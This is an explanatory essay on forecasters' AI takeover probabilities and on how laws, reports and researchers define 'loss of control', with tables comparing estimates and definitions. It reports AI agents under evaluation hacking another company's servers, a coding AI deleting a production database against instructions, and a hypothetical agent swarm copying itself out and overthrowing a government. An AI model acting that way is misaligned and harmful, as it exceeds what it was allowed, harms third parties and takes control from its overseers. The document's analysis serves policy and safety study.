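In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) made the takeover estimate depend on how hard the world tries to prevent takeover. Plan A is strong international cooperation with about ten years for safety work. In Plan D, a small team inside an AI company does what it can with little support, and in Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

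Rodriguez and Cox report a figure from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for a different "Plan A", from the 2026 scenario AI 2040. AI 2040 gave the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Davidson's estimate for AI-enabled coups comes from the host's summary in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several figures after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views. They included estimates by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave new estimates that November as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported his one-year estimate, and EconoTimes' *Christiano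 Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) added his three-year estimate.

| Whose estimate | Event | Time limit | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2025 | Coup by people using AI | 30 years | None stated | About 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | Misaligned AI takeover | None stated | Plan A; Plan D; Plan E | 7%; about 45%; 75% |
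| 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | None stated | Median 25% |
| Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | None stated | About 35% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Total catastrophe | None stated | AI 2040's Plan A happens | About 15% |
| Alex Turner, alignment researcher, 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | None stated | One in three |
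| Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated; higher if labs race without precautions | About 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | Labs take no proactive steps | Near 50% |

Hubinger's and Turner's estimates are the easiest to compare because both concern extinction within ten years, although EconoTimes called Turner's "a separate estimate of AI takeover risk". Greenblatt's figures also compare well with one another because he kept the event fixed. The probability he gave was more than ten times higher under the worst plan than under the best.

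Shlegeris and Hubinger may largely agree about the chance of extinction, even though Shlegeris's figure is 35% and Hubinger's is 10%. Shlegeris mostly accepts Greenblatt's estimates of how many people a takeover would kill, which include a 25% chance of extinction. A 35% chance of takeover times a 25% chance of extinction is about 9%. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt counted any extinction within 300 years of the takeover.

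In November 2026, Christiano said the risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", which gives only an order of magnitude. His three-year figure from the same month assumes that labs take no proactive steps, so subtracting the one-year figure from it does not give his estimate for the second and third years. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a 50% chance that things "end disastrously" if people press ahead as fast as they can. This is probably Christiano's three-year estimate, but the summary omits the time limit and the word "takeover".

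In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports a third number from the same interview. Christiano saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This is the probability that AI will have that ability, which it might never use. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes Christiano's takeover scenario as a swarm of AI agents that gains control of the company running it, copies itself out, takes over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrows the US government. This scenario is a seizure of power, and is much more specific than Christiano's 2023 definition. It is therefore hard to tell from his newer figures how far he has revised the old 22%.

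Davidson's 10% should be counted separately, because it is for a coup led by people. Cognitive Revolution contrasts it with a baseline of perhaps 2% without AI. Armies have seized power in several countries since 2020, so that baseline can't be for the whole world. Davidson presumably had in mind a country like the United States.

The summit survey has the opposite problem because its question was so broad that it included nuclear war. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was considerably more likely. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The attendees also came from a community that worries about these risks, and a commenter objected that the organisers had drawn them mostly from one part of it.

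Better questions would remove some of this spread, but probably not most of it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and skilled forecasters all estimated the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. With seven answers of zero excluded, the middle 90% of the remaining answers still ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

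## "Loss of control" in law and policy, and why "takeover" persists

Laws and official reports usually refer to "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside human direction, and rarely mention AI takeover. The terms overlap, since people would lose control of any AI systems that seized power. But people can also lose control of an AI that has no power over anyone, such as a coding assistant that deletes a customer's files against instructions. Official definitions differ on whether such an incident would count as loss of control.

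### Four official definitions

More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Inside Privacy, its advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, so the report is probably the closest thing to an international consensus. The 2025 edition defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where people could regain control, but only at enormous expense. The 2026 definition includes such cases.

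The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, as explained by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Loss of control is one of four risks that companies following the Code must always assess.

California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, on 29 September 2025. On the same day, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate. Their bill would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It went to committee. By mid-September 2026 it had not reached a vote and its sponsors were pressing for one, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Stanciuc (2026),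 in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote.

| Definition | What must happen | How severe it must be | Whether people can regain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | One or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control | No fixed minimum; outcomes range up to human extinction | Only at extreme cost, or not at all |
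| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No minimum | Not stated |
| California's SB 53 | "Loss of control" of a frontier model, with no definition of the phrase | Death or bodily injury | Not stated |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any one of seven things, such as breaking operators' rules, exceeding the intended scope or subverting shutdown | No minimum for six; the seventh is unpredictable behaviour "harmful to humanity" | Not stated |

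SB 53 also mentions control in its definition of catastrophic risk, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A model that evades the control of its developer or user can pose such a risk, but only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says that lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This makes sense for a reporting law, because developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident and need to know when one has happened. An injury is much easier to recognise than a loss of control. However, the state may hear about some losses of control only after someone is hurt.

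The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the opposite problem of being too broad. One of its seven conditions is that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this includes a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English. This breadth does less harm in a testing programme than it would in a ban, but any count of "loss-of-control scenarios" would mix trivial faults with serious ones. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date".

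None of the four definitions depends on who gains power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does distinguish "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control erodes. These roughly match seizure and gradual handover. The report's chapter covers the active form, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both forms in one definition. Policymakers can avoid the dispute over whether a gradual handover is a takeover by calling both seizure and handover loss of control. But an AI-enabled power grab is not a loss of control under the international definition, because a general who stages a coup with obedient AI still controls the AI.

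### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues wanted a scale because the same event could count as loss of control under one existing definition but not another. Their example was a coding AI that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. This arguably counts under the EU Code, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the international definition, because people easily regained control. They argued that without a clearer definition, officials might raise the alarm over small failures, making the whole risk look speculative, or might miss early signs of a serious failure.

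Their scale has two dimensions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Together these give three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
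- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be. The example given is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see where published scenarios fell. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 described an outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, and the others included wars, pandemics and infrastructure failures. The researchers set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure they adapted from a 2011 US government threshold for a national-level event.

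Relying on economic cost weakens the scale. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on a diagonal line and the graph cannot distinguish a disaster that ends within a day from a milder one that never ends. They thought the two measures were close enough for these 12 scenarios and invited others to find better methods.

For the study of takeover, the more important gap is disempowerment, which they left out of scope because of its "uncertain nature". If people handed their decisions to AI systems, grew rich and could never take the decisions back, a measure of economic damage would show no harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) partly fills this gap by separating cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. The impossible cases include the permanent marginalisation of humanity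 as well as extinction.

### What people would lose

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that even people who write extensively about loss of control often don't explain what control is. Most definitions concern control of the AI itself, such as whether people can constrain or oversee it. Chin and colleagues think that what people ultimately care about is control over things like a reliable supply of food. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires:

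- choosing goals and revising them when necessary;
- sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening;
- having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- keeping the goals of the different parts of a system compatible.

People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. Suppose supermarkets rely on AI systems to order food, and the systems' orders interfere with one another until the shelves are empty. People have lost control of their food supply, but the AI systems don't control it either. Switching them off would not help if nobody remembered how to do the ordering. This is a loss of control in Chin and colleagues' sense, but not a takeover.

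The definition is too broad for a company to use in deciding when to report an incident. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the potential for loss of control in their sense has long existed. One group can also be in control of a situation while another has lost it. The definition is more useful for checking other people's scenarios, because applying it means asking exactly what people could no longer do.

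### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating two of its agents, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* identifies the agents as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions and dated the attack to 9–13 July. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI staff later traced the breach to internal testing on 7 May. OpenAI also disclosed access to accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

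The incident meets the two broadest definitions. Agents that break into another company's servers are operating beyond the scope their operators intended, which is enough under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. OpenAI also failed to direct them reliably, which is arguably enough under the EU Code even if it could have shut them down at any time.

California's law is harder to apply. The press accounts mention no death or injury, so the incident was probably not a reportable "loss of control". But developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to elicit it is exempt. Whether this category applies depends more on what the agents did to OpenAI's controls than on what they did to Hugging Face.

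The incident does not meet the international definition, because the attack ended within days and there is no sign that regaining control was extremely costly. On Apollo's scale it was a deviation, unless the damage turns out to exceed $1.4 billion.

It might rank much higher on the 0-to-5 warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, where the signs of Level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm. But in the institute's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma explained that Level 4 is where people's ability to change course may start to break down, which suggests a lower ranking.

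This was not a takeover under any definition that alignment researchers use. The agents gained access to other people's computers, but not the power to make decisions for OpenAI, Hugging Face or anyone else. People still ran both companies afterwards and investigated what had happened.

The incident is still evidence about the abilities a seizure would require. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged that AI agents could not sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would involve. According to Fortune, OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the attack. The February judgement already looks dated, though those months of work don't show that the agents could have kept going against determined opposition.

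### Who uses which term

News reports mostly called the agents "rogue". The headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) is typical. Politicians used the word too. In a letter that Solender quotes, Hawley and Blumenthal warned of "rogue AI agent swarms", although their own bill uses the term "loss-of-control scenario". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported on a Senate hearing about such agents on 30 September. "Rogue" describes how an AI behaves without specifying what it achieves, so it suits an incident in which the agents did a great deal but gained no power over anyone.

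| Who | Usual term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers and forecasters | AI takeover | Christiano's one-year estimate, November 2026 |
| MIRI | ASI takeover | MIRI's undated page on how one could occur |
| Researchers on concentration of power | AI-enabled coup; human takeover | Forethought's report on coups, 2025 |
| Governments and their expert advisers | Loss of control | EU Code, July 2025; SB 53, September 2025 |
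| Company safety policies | Loss of control, or a list of dangerous abilities | Naver, 2024; xAI, 2025 |
| The press | Rogue AI; sometimes AI takeover | Fatimah, July 2026 |

MIRI uses "ASI takeover" and "ASI extinction scenarios" interchangeably. The two mean nearly the same thing to MIRI because it expects that a superintelligence would only briefly need people to keep things running. Greenblatt's estimate that most takeovers would leave survivors therefore doesn't apply to MIRI's use of the term.

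Company policies vary more than the table suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the policies of 12 developers, and only xAI and Naver list "loss of control" by name. Most of the others list abilities or areas of risk, such as AI self-improvement at OpenAI and autonomous replication at Magic, probably because a company can test a model for an ability before release but cannot test for takeover. The official term may be spreading, since Chin and colleagues report that Meta's 2026 policy addresses loss of control.

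Journalists and advertisers also use "AI takeover" to mean software replacing workers. An article about "the AI takeover of call centres" would normally be about redundancies, not AI systems governing people. Job losses could contribute to a gradual handover, as Kulveit and colleagues argued, but a company that replaces its staff with software has not lost power to the software.

### Why the word survives

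Writers seldom explain why they prefer "takeover", so the reasons for its survival are mostly inferred from how they use it. The most convincing reason is that "takeover" specifies who gains power, whereas "loss of control" specifies only who loses it and can apply even when nobody gains any, as in the supermarket example.

There is good evidence that researchers need this distinction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only "loss of control from power-seeking AI" and excludes systems that are merely unpredictable. Adding "from power-seeking AI" gives the policy term nearly the same meaning as "takeover". Chin and colleagues also observe that discussions of AI loss of control are typically about takeover by capable, misaligned AI.

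Forecasting is probably another reason "takeover" persists. A takeover is an outcome, so people can estimate the chance that it will happen by a given date. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, loss of control has already happened, so there is no point in forecasting whether it ever will. Forecasters such as Christiano and Greenblatt have given probabilities for takeover, but it is an inference that they keep the word for this purpose. The advantage is also limited, because the international definition of loss of control describes an outcome too.

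People also know the idea from films. In a September 2026 social media post quoted by Solender, President Trump dismissed "AI taking over the World" as a hoax and didn't need to explain what he meant. This familiarity plausibly helps the word survive, though that is hard to show.

Critics usually complain that the films make a serious risk sound like science fiction. The journalist Matthew Yglesias has defended comparisons with *The Terminator*, arguing that Skynet, rather than the killer robots, is a good way to think about AI risk. The comparison works for the military handing its weapons to a computer, but less well for the open war that follows, because Skynet skips the covert phase that Bostrom described.

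Replacing "takeover" with "loss of control" has not removed the association with science fiction. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that people in AI policy often think of loss of control as speculative and "closer to science fiction scenarios". When the interviewer for its *Q&A* suggested readers might picture "a robot uprising", co-author Mariami Tkeshelashvili replied that loss of control "isn't about robots taking over". If the official term also reminds people of science fiction films, giving up "takeover" would achieve less than its critics hope.

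"Loss of control" has the advantage of sounding like an engineering term. The Institute for Security and Technology compares it to accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, in which complex systems behaved in ways their operators could not correct in time. Officials can discuss such a risk without first agreeing that machines might one day rule. But the older uses don't help define the term for AI. When Stix and colleagues looked for a definition to borrow from other industries, they found that "loss of control" could mean anything from a swerving car to missing nuclear fuel.
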